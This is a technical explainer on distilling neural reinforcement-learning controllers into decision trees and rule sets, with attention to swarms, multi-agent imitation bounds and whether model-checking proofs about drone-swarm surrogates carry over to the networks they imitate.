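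The timing of mistakes matters too. A fidelity of 98% over 200-step episodes could mean four wrong actions in every episode, or 49 perfect episodes and one in which every action is wrong.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared four types of surrogate on nine control tasks and found that a surrogate with lower error did not necessarily get more reward. They attribute this to small deviations that compound until the robot follows a different path. Their clearest example is the inverted double pendulum, two linked poles balancing on a cart, where even a slightly wrong push can greatly affect stability.

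Discrete actions show the same mismatch. Qian and colleagues fitted several surrogates to a network that lands a spacecraft in the game LunarLander:

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression scores each action with a weighted sum of the readings and picks the action with the highest score. Here it disagreed with the network more often than the tree did, yet earned over four times as much reward. The network was among the weaker ones in the comparison, so some of the disagreements may have corrected its errors. Differences also look larger when they are expressed as percentages of a low reward. An earlier study of Atari games, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), found a surrogate with 82.9%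 fidelity that performed poorly and another with 54.7% fidelity that outperformed its network.

These figures don't explain why fidelity and reward diverge. Qian and colleagues measure fidelity in situations that the network visits, but the tree earns its reward in the situations that it visits itself. The tree may disagree with the network more often there, or it may disagree equally often but at moments when disagreeing does more harm. Measuring fidelity in those situations too would help to distinguish the two explanations. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic, which makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the network. If a surrogate is only meant to describe the network, earning 198% of the network's reward is evidence that it copies the network poorly.

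A tree can earn the same reward as the network it was extracted from and still be less safe. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for toy Pong that matched its network's perfect reward, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball, while the network did not fail from that position. They repaired the tree by adding a test at the top of it, and the solver found no further failures.

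### A pendulum that balances without settling

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* examines how the surrogate moves as well as whether it succeeds. The task is to balance a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3. The researchers used TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, to train a network with two hidden layers of 256 nodes each. The network reached the maximum reward of 1,000 in every test episode.

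To collect data for the tree, they added random noise to the network's actions. This pushed the pole close to falling, so the record shows how the network recovers. They also emphasised the first moments of each episode, when the pole is least steady. One of the inputs to their depth-7 tree is a combination that the researchers call pole urgency,

urgency = θ + K·ω,

where θ is the pole's angle, ω is how fast the angle is changing, and K is a constant. A single test on this sum does the work of a whole staircase of tests on θ and ω.

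The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, a success rate of 100%. The study describes the correlation between the tree's forces and the network's as strong. The tree's control is quantised because each leaf has one fixed force, so its outputs form horizontal bands when plotted.

The network holds the pole nearly still, but under the tree the pole keeps swinging between two angles, a motion known as a limit cycle. The force also changes direction rapidly (chattering), which could wear out a real motor. The researchers suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter.

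A simpler example shows how fixed forces lead to a limit cycle. Suppose a robot has to stop at a marked point and is 0.4 m past it. A network that halves the distance at each step moves the robot to 0.2 m, then 0.1 m, then 0.05 m. A tree with two leaves, "move back 0.3 m" and "move forward 0.3 m", moves it to 0.1 m, then to −0.2 m, and then back and forth between those two positions forever. If fidelity compares only the direction of movement, the tree scores 100%, because both controllers always move toward the mark.

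The study claims that its results mathematically prove bounded-input bounded-output stability, which means that limited disturbances can cause only limited motion. But the evidence is a set of simulated episodes, and a proof would have to cover every disturbance up to some size, including those not tested. By the calculation in the previous section, 50 successes in 50 independent episodes support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that fewer than about 6% of such episodes fail.

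The numbers are also inconsistent. The study reports a swing of about ±0.5 radians and describes it as within the failure limit of ±0.209 radians. A pole that swung that far would have ended the episode, so at least one figure must be wrong. The success rate suggests that the real swing is smaller. The error doesn't make the limit cycle or the chattering less believable, because control theory predicts both for a controller with a few fixed forces.

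Bastani and colleagues had already found that their tree and their network both earned the maximum reward for balancing a pole on a cart, but that neither was stable in the stricter sense of bringing the system to rest at the goal. They then extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf from a different controller, which was designed with standard methods from control theory. They proved this tree stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls continuously until the system is at rest. The proof holds for a polynomial approximation of the physics and covers every starting state in which position, angle and both velocities are within 0.03 of zero.

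### Fidelity against size

A larger tree can usually copy its network more closely, but the number of tests grows quickly as the error shrinks. For the diagonal boundary in the section on decision trees, the tree needed 49 tests to bring the error down to 1%. With the same kind of staircase, halving the error roughly doubles the number of tests, so an error of 0.1% takes 499.

Whether a tree of that size is readable depends on what the reader wants to do with it. In their comparison of 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues distinguish between working out a single action, which they approximate by computing time per decision, and reading the entire policy, which they approximate by file size. A large tree can do well on time and badly on size. Farooq and Iqbal's smaller trees need at most 15 tests to reach an action, which anyone can follow. Reading all 1,800 tests at ten seconds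 each would take five hours, and the reader would still have to work out how they combine. Kohler and colleagues cite the argument that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

The readability measurements make sense only after every policy is rewritten as plain step-by-step code. Before that, policies of the same type scored as almost equally readable regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts studies with human readers. After the rewriting, no type of policy had the best balance of readability and reward on all tasks. The comparison does not include fidelity, so a small policy that behaves differently from its network can still rank highly.

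In 2024, Kohler and colleagues objected that VIPER's trees have too many rules to be interpretable. Their own oblique trees, with only 64 nodes, matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report error, reward and size together for all nine tasks. Their surrogates are sets of rules, each of which applies in a region with slanted boundaries and computes the action with a linear formula. To compare sizes across surrogates, they count the non-zero constants in the boundaries and formulas and add the number of conditions. For MountainCar, two rules with a total size of 16 perform as well as the network. Ordinary trees were much larger on every task except the running robot HalfCheetah, where they performed much worse. On some tasks they earned less than 75% of the network's reward. The comparison supports using slanted boundaries and putting formulas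 in the leaves, at least for tasks with up to 17 sensor readings and six motors.

A high fidelity score is weaker evidence that people can read the result. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to judge the surrogates and left a survey of human readers for future work. All six models preferred the rules to the trees on seven of the nine tasks, but it is not yet known whether human readers would agree.

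A small tree can also be unreadable because its inputs mean nothing to a person. Qian and colleagues' tree for Ms. Pac-Man reaches an action by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08. The features are outputs of another neural network that processes the screen, and nobody has worked out what they stand for.

Qian and colleagues gave this kind of tree to 50 people and asked them to work out its action in several game situations. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so the test measures how well people can read the tree, not how well they can predict the network. Someone who perfectly reads a tree with 78% fidelity will still be wrong about the network's action in 22% of the situations used to measure that fidelity.

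## States that only a group of robots produces

In a swarm, the other robots determine many of the situations in which a surrogate has to match its network. A collective state is a joint state that arises only when several robots interact, such as a jam in a doorway or two clusters merging. Small groups may encounter some kinds of collective state rarely or never.

For the example robot, "crowded" means at least four neighbours within sensor range. A group of four robots can't produce this reading, because each robot has only three neighbours. Suppose the sensor range is 2 m and the robots stand at random positions on a floor of 20 by 20 m. Ignoring the walls, any one neighbour is within range 3.1% of the time, and the share of crowded readings rises steeply with the size of the group:

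| Robots on the floor | Crowded readings |
|---|---|
| 4 | none |
| 5 | one in a million |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 50 | 6.8% |

An engineer who records 100,000 decisions from five scattered robots will probably not get a single crowded reading. Robots that all head for the same target would crowd together far more.

A surrogate's fidelity can therefore fall when the swarm grows, even though neither the surrogate nor the network has changed. Assume that a surrogate agrees with its network on 99.2% of decisions in sparse states and 60% in dense ones. In a small group, dense states make up 0.5% of the data, and in a larger swarm they make up 30%:

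small group: 0.995 × 99.2% + 0.005 × 60% = 99.0%

larger swarm: 0.70 × 99.2% + 0.30 × 60% = 87.4%

The score from the small group is almost no evidence of how the surrogate performs in dense states, because it would still have been 98.7% if the surrogate had been wrong in every one of them. The numbers in this example are invented, but disagreements do concentrate in crowds. In a study of simulated drones, 68% of them lay in crowded regions.

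An engineer can report fidelity separately for each number of neighbours, so that others can recalculate overall fidelity for a different swarm. This works only if robots in dense groups encounter the same situations in both swarms. A jam of fifty robots contains arrangements that don't occur in a jam of six, and the surrogate's fidelity may be below 60% in those arrangements.

### How one robot's mistake reaches the others

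The share of dense states depends on the size of the swarm, but when surrogates control the robots, the surrogates' mistakes can also raise it. A robot that turns the wrong way gets closer to its neighbours, which lowers their gap readings and puts them in a dense state too, where their surrogates are less reliable.

If each wrong move puts one neighbour into a dense state for one decision, and that neighbour then makes a mistake 40% of the time, each mistake causes 0.4 new ones on average. One initial mistake therefore leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, mistakes in total. If each wrong move disturbs two neighbours, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. With three neighbours, each mistake causes 1.2 new ones on average, and the chain can keep growing until it reaches most of the swarm.

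Neighbouring robots controlled by networks might stop the chain by moving aside. If networks control the whole swarm and the surrogate only describes them, its mistakes don't disturb any real robot. But a simulation in which every robot runs the surrogate may show jams that the real swarm avoids, or miss jams that it gets into.

### How errors grow over an episode

For a single robot, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of H, the episode length. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of the same form for a team by treating all its members as one agent that chooses a joint action. The loss in reward is at most of order εH², where ε measures errors in the joint action. If 20 robots each disagree with their networks on 0.1% of decisions, up to 2% of the joint actions contain a disagreement, so the bound gets weaker with every robot added.

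Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, study very large groups directly. A mean-field game is a model with infinitely many identical agents, in which no single agent affects the crowd but the crowd can affect every agent. The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and episodes have a fixed length.
- Rewards and movements change smoothly with the distribution of the population over the states.
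- The original controllers are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone.
- Rewards are bounded when the original controllers make up the population.

The constant λ limits how strongly the population affects an agent's movements, and μ does the same for its rewards. R is the largest possible reward per step, positive or negative, among the original controllers. The error ε₁ is the difference between the imitator's and the original's action probabilities, averaged over the situations that the originals reach and taken at the worst time step. For controllers that always pick one action, it is twice the disagreement rate. The loss is the amount that one agent could gain by switching to the best available policy while all the others keep imitating. Its bounds are

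if the population doesn't affect movement: loss ≤ H²(R + 2μ)·ε₁,

if it does: loss ≤ (H²R + 2(1 + λ)ᴴ(R + μ)/λ²)·ε₁.

The second bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, with R = 1 and μ = 0, and an engineer wants to guarantee a loss of at most 10 points. If the population has no effect on movement, one disagreement in 8,000 decisions is acceptable. With λ = 0.1, the bound allows only one in 7.6 billion. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 23 billion independent tests without a disagreement.

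Real losses may be much smaller than the bound, since Ramponi and colleagues don't claim that it is tight and knew of no matching lower bound. They give an example in which errors spread in this way. Agents start in a safe state but can fall into a trap, where they lose one point per step and can't leave. One action leads straight into the trap. The other is safe while the trap is empty, but becomes more likely to lead there as more agents are trapped. The original controllers always choose the second action, so no agent is ever trapped.

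A jam that blocks the way for other robots has a similar effect. The table follows from the example's equations if an imitator picks the wrong action 0.1% of the time and the chance of being drawn in equals the share of agents already trapped:

| Steps | Chance that a lone imitator among originals is trapped | Share trapped if all agents are imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64% |
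| 12 | 1.2% | 98% |

The imitator's fidelity is 99.9% in both columns, measured in the situations the originals encounter. When every agent is an imitator, the share of trapped agents roughly doubles at each step until nearly all are trapped. This is an extreme case, because robots can often back out of a jam. Agents in this model also choose actions based only on their own state and the time step, without observing the crowd. Robots that sense a jam may avoid it, or their surrogates may react wrongly and make it worse.

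The bound becomes quadratic again if the engineer measures the error in a population made up entirely of imitators. To do this, the engineer compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs in that population and in a group of originals. This comparison doesn't improve the surrogate, but it includes the jams that the imitators cause together.

### Running one tree or all of them

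Methods for extracting trees from several networks also differ in whether the trees run together during training. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces two extensions of single-robot VIPER. The first, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree while networks control all the other agents. The second, also called MAVIPER, runs all the trees together from the second round on. HYDRAVIPER, the method in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, also runs the trees together.

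IVIPER's data never include the results of two trees making mistakes at the same time. This is a serious gap if the trees will replace the networks. If the networks stay in control, IVIPER's data may be the most relevant of the three, because all but one of the agents behave as they will in use. Recordings of the full-size group with networks controlling every robot would be even more relevant.

The methods also weight the records differently. Let x be the joint situation, aᵢ the action of agent i, and Vᵢ and Qᵢ the values used in VIPER's weight, calculated for agent i's reward.

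IVIPER: wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, the others' network actions), with the minimum over aᵢ.

MAVIPER calculates the weight of state x for agent i as wᵢ(x) = average of [Qᵢ(x, i's network action, the others' actions) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, the others' actions)], where the minimum is over agent i's actions aᵢ and the average is over the other agents' possible actions.

HYDRAVIPER gives each state x the weight w(x) = V̄(x) − min Q̄(x, a), where the minimum is over all joint actions a of the team. The bars mean an average over the team's members, and agents outside the team keep the actions their networks output.

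Suppose two robots are driving toward each other and their networks make both of them brake. Both robots have the same invented Q-values: 10 if both brake, 9 if only one does, and −10 if neither does, because they crash. The weights are

- IVIPER: 10 − 9 = 1, because the other robot always brakes.
- MAVIPER: the average of 10 − 9 and 9 − (−10), which is 10 if both of the other robot's actions count equally.
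- HYDRAVIPER: 10 − (−10) = 20, because the worst joint action is for both robots to drive on.

IVIPER gives this situation little weight, so each tree may use its few leaves on something else and learn to keep driving. That is fairly safe when a network controls the other robot, but it causes a crash when another such tree does. The other two methods give the situation enough weight to make this less likely.

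HYDRAVIPER's weights have drawbacks in large groups. Every member of a team learns from the same weighted records, so a near-collision between two robots also fills the training set of a third robot on the far side of the floor. In a large team, some pair is almost always at risk of crashing, so the weights may no longer single out particular situations. Finding the worst joint action also becomes impractical, because seven drones with five actions each have 78,125 joint actions, and twenty have about 95 trillion. HYDRAVIPER can divide a large group into smaller teams, but the weights then ignore simultaneous mistakes by robots in different teams.

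### Discarding the hard joint states

MAVIPER also has a rule that affects fidelity more directly. The trees grow one level at a time, and before each new level the algorithm predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded situation. It discards any situation in which too few of these predictions match the networks' actions. In the experiments, Milani and colleagues required at least N − 1 of the N agents' predictions to match.

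The reasoning is that one correct action is of little use if the rest of the team gets it wrong. But the rule removes mainly the joint states that are hardest to copy. With the fidelities assumed earlier, 99.2% in sparse states and 60% in dense ones, it would discard these shares of the records:

| Agents | Sparse records discarded | Dense records discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 35% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 84% |
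| 20 | 1% | 99.95% |

The calculation assumes that the agents make mistakes independently and that they are all in the same kind of state at once. Milani and colleagues used the rule only with teams of two or three. In a swarm of twenty, it could remove nearly all the data about jams.

Discarding records of hopeless situations can be sensible when a small tree will replace its network, because the tree has few leaves. When the tree is meant to describe the network, however, an auditor most needs those records, and could keep them for testing even if the tree is never trained on them.

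### Results with two to seven agents

In one of Milani and colleagues' tasks, an IVIPER tree can work well beside a network, but two IVIPER trees often fail together. Two defenders have to cover two targets while an adversary tries to find out which target is real. Replacing one defender's network with an IVIPER tree of up to six tests left the team with more than 75% of its original performance. When trees of up to four tests controlled both defenders against a network-controlled adversary, IVIPER's pair succeeded in 32% of episodes, compared with 76% for MAVIPER's pair and 90% for the networks. Both IVIPER trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, whereas MAVIPER's trees usually concentrated on one target each.

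*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* compares all three methods on this task and three others, with at most four tests per decision. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to spread out over three targets without colliding. The other two tasks use simulated traffic lights on real road layouts in Cologne and Ingolstadt. Higher numbers are better in the defence task, and lower numbers are better in the rest:

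| Task | Agents using trees | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (penalty) | 3 | 122.67 | 160.87 | 144.35 | 144.48 |
| Defending two targets (reward) | 2 | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| Cologne (queue length) | 3 | 18.94 | 22.06 | 25.85 | 16.72 |
| Ingolstadt (queue length) | 7 | 23.01 | 21.51 | 24.26 | 19.77 |

In cooperative navigation, IVIPER's penalty is 31% higher than the networks', while MAVIPER's and HYDRAVIPER's are about 18% higher. HYDRAVIPER took 206 seconds to reach that result, and MAVIPER took 21,189. In the road tasks, MAVIPER did worse than IVIPER in both cities, so running all the trees together did not guarantee a better result.

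Trees fitted only to recordings of the networks did far worse. Their average queue in Ingolstadt was 169, about seven times as long as the networks', and their penalty in cooperative navigation was 221. These trees also learned from unweighted records, so the source of the data may not explain the whole difference.

HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues in Ingolstadt than the networks they were meant to imitate, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Exact copies would have produced the same queues on average, so the trees must choose different actions from the networks in at least some situations. The queue lengths don't show how often they differ, and neither study reports it.

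The results are therefore evidence about replacing networks in groups much smaller than most swarms. The seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt were the largest coordinated team that HYDRAVIPER's developers knew of in work on readable multi-agent controllers. Unlike traffic lights, robots also move, so their neighbours change.

There are experiments with larger groups of language-model agents. *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distils a single rule that 16 to 64 agents share. The training data include complete runs of the group, from which the student model learns to predict how each agent's local surroundings change after a decision. It would not need to learn this to copy individual decisions. The student is a language model, so the method doesn't produce a readable surrogate, but a decision tree could also be trained on data from complete group runs.

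### When one robot departs from the pattern

Recordings of the full group still leave out situations that never occur while every robot behaves normally. Suppose the robots always pass through a doorway one at a time. A surrogate could match the network in every recorded run but still respond badly when a robot with a jammed wheel stops in the doorway.

Tang and colleagues prove that this problem can be as severe as the episode length, H, allows. They measure regret, the most that any agent could gain by departing from its assigned actions while the others follow theirs. In their example, the original team and its imitator act identically in every state that either team visits. If one agent departs from its assigned action, the team enters a state missing from the recordings, where the imitator may do anything. The imitator's regret can then exceed the original's by an amount proportional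 to H, even with unlimited recordings of normal runs.

The theorem is about self-interested agents, which swarm robots usually aren't. But a broken wheel can put the group into an unrecorded state just as a deliberate choice can, and an opponent may try to force a military swarm into one.

One remedy requires every state to occur in the recordings with a frequency of at least β. If the original team can recover from any single departure with a loss of at most u, ordinary imitation has a regret gap of order εuH/β. This guarantee is weak when β is tiny, as it would be for crowded readings in recordings of five scattered robots. MALICE, an algorithm by Tang and colleagues, removes the factor 1/β by reweighting the recordings, but it still requires every state to occur in them.

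Their other algorithm, BLADES, extends DAgger to groups and so suits extraction better. It runs the team under each deviation to be guarded against, with one agent deviating at a time, and has the expert label the resulting situations. The regret gap is of order εuH. As with DAgger, u can be as large as H in the worst case, which makes the bound quadratic in H.

Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work, and testing every departure would be impossible in a large swarm. An engineer can still test the most likely ones in a simulator, for instance by stopping one robot, reversing its steering or blinding its sensors. The engineer can then train the surrogate on the decisions that the other robots' networks make in response.

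### Reading the rules of a flying swarm

In *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots* (2009), Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano extracted rules from a network that controlled a whole simulated swarm. Twenty small fixed-wing aircraft without GPS or cameras had to find a person on the ground and relay radio messages between that person and a base. Each aircraft's network had four hidden nodes and chose a turn rate based on the aircraft's compass heading and the number of radio links to the base and to the person.

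The researchers watched the best evolved swarm and described what it did. The aircraft formed a chain that grew northward from the base, swept from west to east until it found the person, and then circled on the spot. From the paths of individual aircraft, the researchers identified five simple behaviours and turned them into a new controller with three cases:

- If the aircraft is connected to both the base and the person, it circles as tightly as it can.
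- If it is connected only to the base, it advances in the direction where the person might be.
- If it has lost the base, it heads back.

To move in a chosen direction, an aircraft keeps turning but makes tighter turns when it faces the wrong way, so advancing and returning each require two turn radii. The chain also sweeps sideways along the edge of the base's radio range, although no rule specifies this movement. The sweep arises because aircraft turn differently when connected and when disconnected, so an aircraft that repeatedly loses and regains contact doesn't retrace its path.

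The rules are so simple that a formula can predict part of the group's behaviour. An aircraft with speed v and turn radii r₁ and r₂ advances at an average speed of 2v(r₂ − r₁)/(π(r₁ + r₂)). At 10 m/s with radii of 16 and 25 m, this is about 1.4 m/s. Hauert and colleagues used their geometric model to choose radii for five different search areas, and the simulated swarms covered the areas as intended. In 100 trials over an area of 500 by 500 m, the swarm found every person. The connection then lasted, with interruptions, until the end of each trial, and a median of 81% of the messages arrived.

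The evolved chain swings round the base like the hand of a clock, while the new controller, which was never meant to be an exact copy, moves its chain sideways along a row of radio beacons. Its success shows that the researchers understood the strategy well enough to reuse it, but they did not measure how often the two controllers would choose the same turn rate, and they left safety analysis to later work. The network was also unusually easy to read, because it had only three inputs and two of them already summarised the state of the group.

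### Different rules for the same swarm

Watching a swarm does not always reveal which rules its members follow. In *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) tried to recover the controllers of 20 simulated agents from their movements alone. The original controllers were behaviour trees, which are also readable, rather than neural networks, so the researchers could check the recovered controllers exactly. Each tree combined three of nine possible actions, such as moving toward neighbours, avoiding them, moving at random or heading north-east.

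An evolutionary algorithm searched for trees that produced similar group motion, as measured by eight quantities such as the swarm's centre, radius and density. It recovered the exact original tree in 75 of 100 cases. With trees of six actions, the number fell to 43.

Many of the errors involved random motion, which the method failed to identify in 22 of 37 cases. In 18 of those it chose collision avoidance instead. Alharthi and colleagues explain that avoiding neighbours can look like random motion when another rule keeps pulling the agents together. Too little searching is probably not the main cause, because each search tested up to 1,500 candidates, including repeats, and only 165 trees with three actions exist if the order of the actions doesn't matter.

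Matching a swarm's overall motion is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has the right rule for each robot. In one of these cases, the original tree combined random motion, attraction to neighbours and a pull to the north-east, while the extracted tree had collision avoidance in place of random motion. The two swarms moved alike when the agents were close together. The difference would show in an agent with no neighbours in range, which would wander under the original tree but head straight north-east under the extracted one.

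## Whether a proof about the surrogate covers the network

Suppose a model checker proves that drones controlled by extracted trees keep their risk of collision below 1%, but the drones that actually fly use the original networks. The proof covers those drones only if three premises are true:

1. In a mathematical model of the task, the surrogates satisfy the property.
2. The networks act like the surrogates wherever a difference could affect the property.
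3. The model represents the world accurately enough, including the other robots.

Together, these premises imply that the networks satisfy the property in the world. A model checker can establish only what the surrogates do in the model, so the engineer has to support the other premises in some other way. Farooq and Iqbal describe their June 2026 drone study as the first to apply the whole procedure to learned controllers for communicating robots. The study reports enough numbers to test each premise.

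### From the drones' networks to a model checker

In the main experiment, five drones search for three targets on the 20 by 20 grid described in the introduction. Each message between drones is one of 128 symbols and has a range of 8 cells.

A tree that reads only the raw observations agrees with its network on 78.2% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal gave the tree extra inputs designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. Adding spatial inputs raises this agreement, called fidelity, to 89.4%, then inputs about communication raise it to 94.7% and inputs about the task to 97.9%. The network's short list of message symbols also helps, since fidelity was only 86.3% and 84.7% for two other types of network whose messages are lists of real numbers.

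A program then translates the trees into the input language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Two drones have about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of position, velocity, message and other variables, but they can reach only about 160,000 of these, mainly because a drone moves at most one cell per step. To avoid building a model of all five drones together, Farooq and Iqbal check each of the ten pairs separately and add up the results. This takes 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

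They check 18 properties, written as formulas such as

P≤0.01 [eventually collision],

which requires the probability of a collision during the 200-step episode to be at most 1%. Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results for six of the properties:

| Property | Requirement | Trees, by model checking | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
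| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones capture all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The trees satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five that concern safety. The two safety properties missing from the table are deadlock (0.8%, limit 2%) and staying connected by radio (94.3%, minimum 90%). The trees failed the other two properties because they did not capture all targets often enough and specialised in different roles with a probability of 68.8%, below the required 75%.

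### What the proof establishes in the model

The premise about the trees in the model has the best support. A policy in a finite model produces a Markov chain, and *COOL-MC* (2026) explains that this chain fully describes the policy's observable behaviour in that model. PRISM calculates probabilities from the chain instead of estimating them from samples.

The calculation still depends on the formulas, and two of the results look inconsistent. One property requires the drones to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%, and the trees satisfy it. Another requires them to capture all targets within 200 steps, and the trees meet this requirement in 43.8% of episodes. There are only three targets, and Farooq and Iqbal evaluate every property over 200 steps, so the two formulas should describe the same event. Unless the code defines them differently, at least one result is wrong.

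The sample formula for a collision also misses some head-on crashes. It is true only when two drones are in the same cell at the same time. Two real drones flying toward each other from neighbouring cells would crash, but in the model they swap cells and never meet this condition.

A true property can also be too weak. A team with a collision risk of 0.3% per episode that flies ten episodes a day can expect a collision about once a month. Farooq and Iqbal cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), which aims to alert human pilots to the hazard and improve their training, procedures and scanning. Whoever certifies a swarm therefore has to justify the acceptable risk in some other way.

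### How far the networks can depart from the trees

Running every episode twice, once with the network controlling the robot and once with the surrogate, would show how much a disagreement between them can matter. Both runs would have the same starting position and the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. The runs would stay identical at least until the controllers first chose different actions, so an episode without any disagreement would have the same outcome in both.

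Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 episodes in this way. The surrogate collides in three of them, and the two controllers disagree at some point in 40. In the other 960 episodes, the network collides exactly when the surrogate does, so the network collides in at most 43 of the 1,000.

The disagreement rate gives a limit on the number of episodes with a disagreement. Let εₜ be the probability that the two controllers would choose different actions at step t while the network is in control. The probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement is at most the sum of these values, so

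|p(network) − p(surrogate)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = Hε,

where p is the probability of a violation, such as a collision, and ε is the average disagreement rate over the H steps. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) uses the same limit on the chance of any mistake in a proof about imitators. The engineer can also measure ε while the surrogate is in control, because both runs pass through the same situations up to the first disagreement.

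This bound grows with H, whereas the bound by Ross and colleagues in the section on decision trees grows with H². Their bound adds up penalties over all steps, and one mistake may lead to a penalty at every later step. Here an episode counts only once, however many collisions follow the mistake.

In a group of N robots, any robot can cause the first disagreement, so the bound becomes NHε. The rate ε is an average over all the robots, and the engineer has to measure it in the full group, including when the robots are crowded together.

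Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly better bound under a stronger condition. They compare two systems that look alike from outside and can match each other's moves at every step, except with a probability of at most ε. Over k steps, the probabilities of any property then differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For ε = 0.1% and 200 steps, this gives 18.1%, compared with 20% from the simpler bound. But the 18.1% figure requires ε to hold in every state. A fidelity score is an average, so it supports only the 20% limit.

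Both bounds require a time limit. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) points out that nearly equivalent systems can differ greatly in whether they ever reach a given state. Suppose a surrogate never collides, but its network has a 0.1% chance of colliding at each step. The network then has an 18% chance of colliding within 200 steps, and it will almost certainly collide eventually if the drone keeps flying. Farooq and Iqbal's 200-step results therefore can't support a claim about drones that operate indefinitely.

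### The bound for five drones

Farooq and Iqbal state the bound without the number of robots. With ε = 2.1% and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, so the bound permits a collision probability of up to 420% for the networks and, as they acknowledge, rules out nothing. Including the number of robots makes the bound five times larger for five drones. Together, the five drones make up to 1,000 decisions per episode, and at a rate of 2.1%, the tree and network disagree on up to 21 of them on average. With seven drones, fidelity falls to 96.8% and that figure rises to about 45.

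The trees' collision probability is 0.3% and the limit is 1%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements. To stay within that, the rate would have to be below

ε = 0.007 / (5 × 200) = 0.000007,

or one disagreement in about 143,000 decisions. The trees have one in 48. Raising the depth limit from 15 to 20 tests increases fidelity only to 98.3%, which still means 17 disagreements per episode. The test set is also too small to demonstrate such a low rate. By the sampling rule from the section on testing extracted machines, 20,000 independent decisions without a single disagreement would only show that the rate is below 0.015%, about twenty times too high.

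The networks may still be safe, because the bound assumes that every disagreement may lead to a collision. In the simulations, robots controlled by the networks collided in only 0.2% of episodes, so nearly all the disagreements must be harmless.

Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occur. Of these, 68% happen when a drone has at least three neighbours within communication range, and 7% happen within two cells of another drone. They conclude that the trees copy the networks less well in crowds, which affects cooperation more than safety.

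At 21 disagreements per episode, the 7% figure still means that about 1.5 disagreements per episode occur at a distance from which two drones can collide on the next step. How reliable the trees are at that distance depends on how often drones get that close. If drones make 20% of their decisions there, the local disagreement rate is 0.7%, but if they make only 1% there, it is about 15%, seven times the average. A disagreement farther away can also lead to a collision by putting two drones on course to meet several steps later.

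The agreement between the trees' and the networks' safety results is better evidence. Farooq and Iqbal report a difference of 0.1 points for collisions, with a margin of error of 0.09, and 0.6 points for separation, with a margin of 0.29. They describe these differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than its margin of error, so the differences are probably real, though small.

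The networks did better than the trees on all six properties in the table, so here the proof understated the networks' safety. The method does not guarantee this. A tree could also be safer than its network, and the proof would then overstate the network's safety.

### Adding up pairs of drones

If any two drones in the team collide, then at least one pair has collided. The team's risk is therefore at most the sum of the risks of all pairs. With five drones, the ten pairs add up to 0.3%, or an average of 0.03% per pair. If the risk per pair stays the same, the sum grows with the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2:

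| Drones | Pairs | Sum of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.30% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.63% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.84% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.08% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.35% |
| 20 | 190 | 5.70% |

With nine drones, the sum is just above the 1% limit, although rounding in the 0.3% could account for that. With ten, it exceeds 1% however the figure was rounded. The sum is an upper bound, so a team of ten could still be within the limit if several collisions tend to happen in the same episode. But if the pairs collide independently, the true risk is 1.34%, almost the same as the sum. The risk per pair would probably also rise if more drones shared the same grid.

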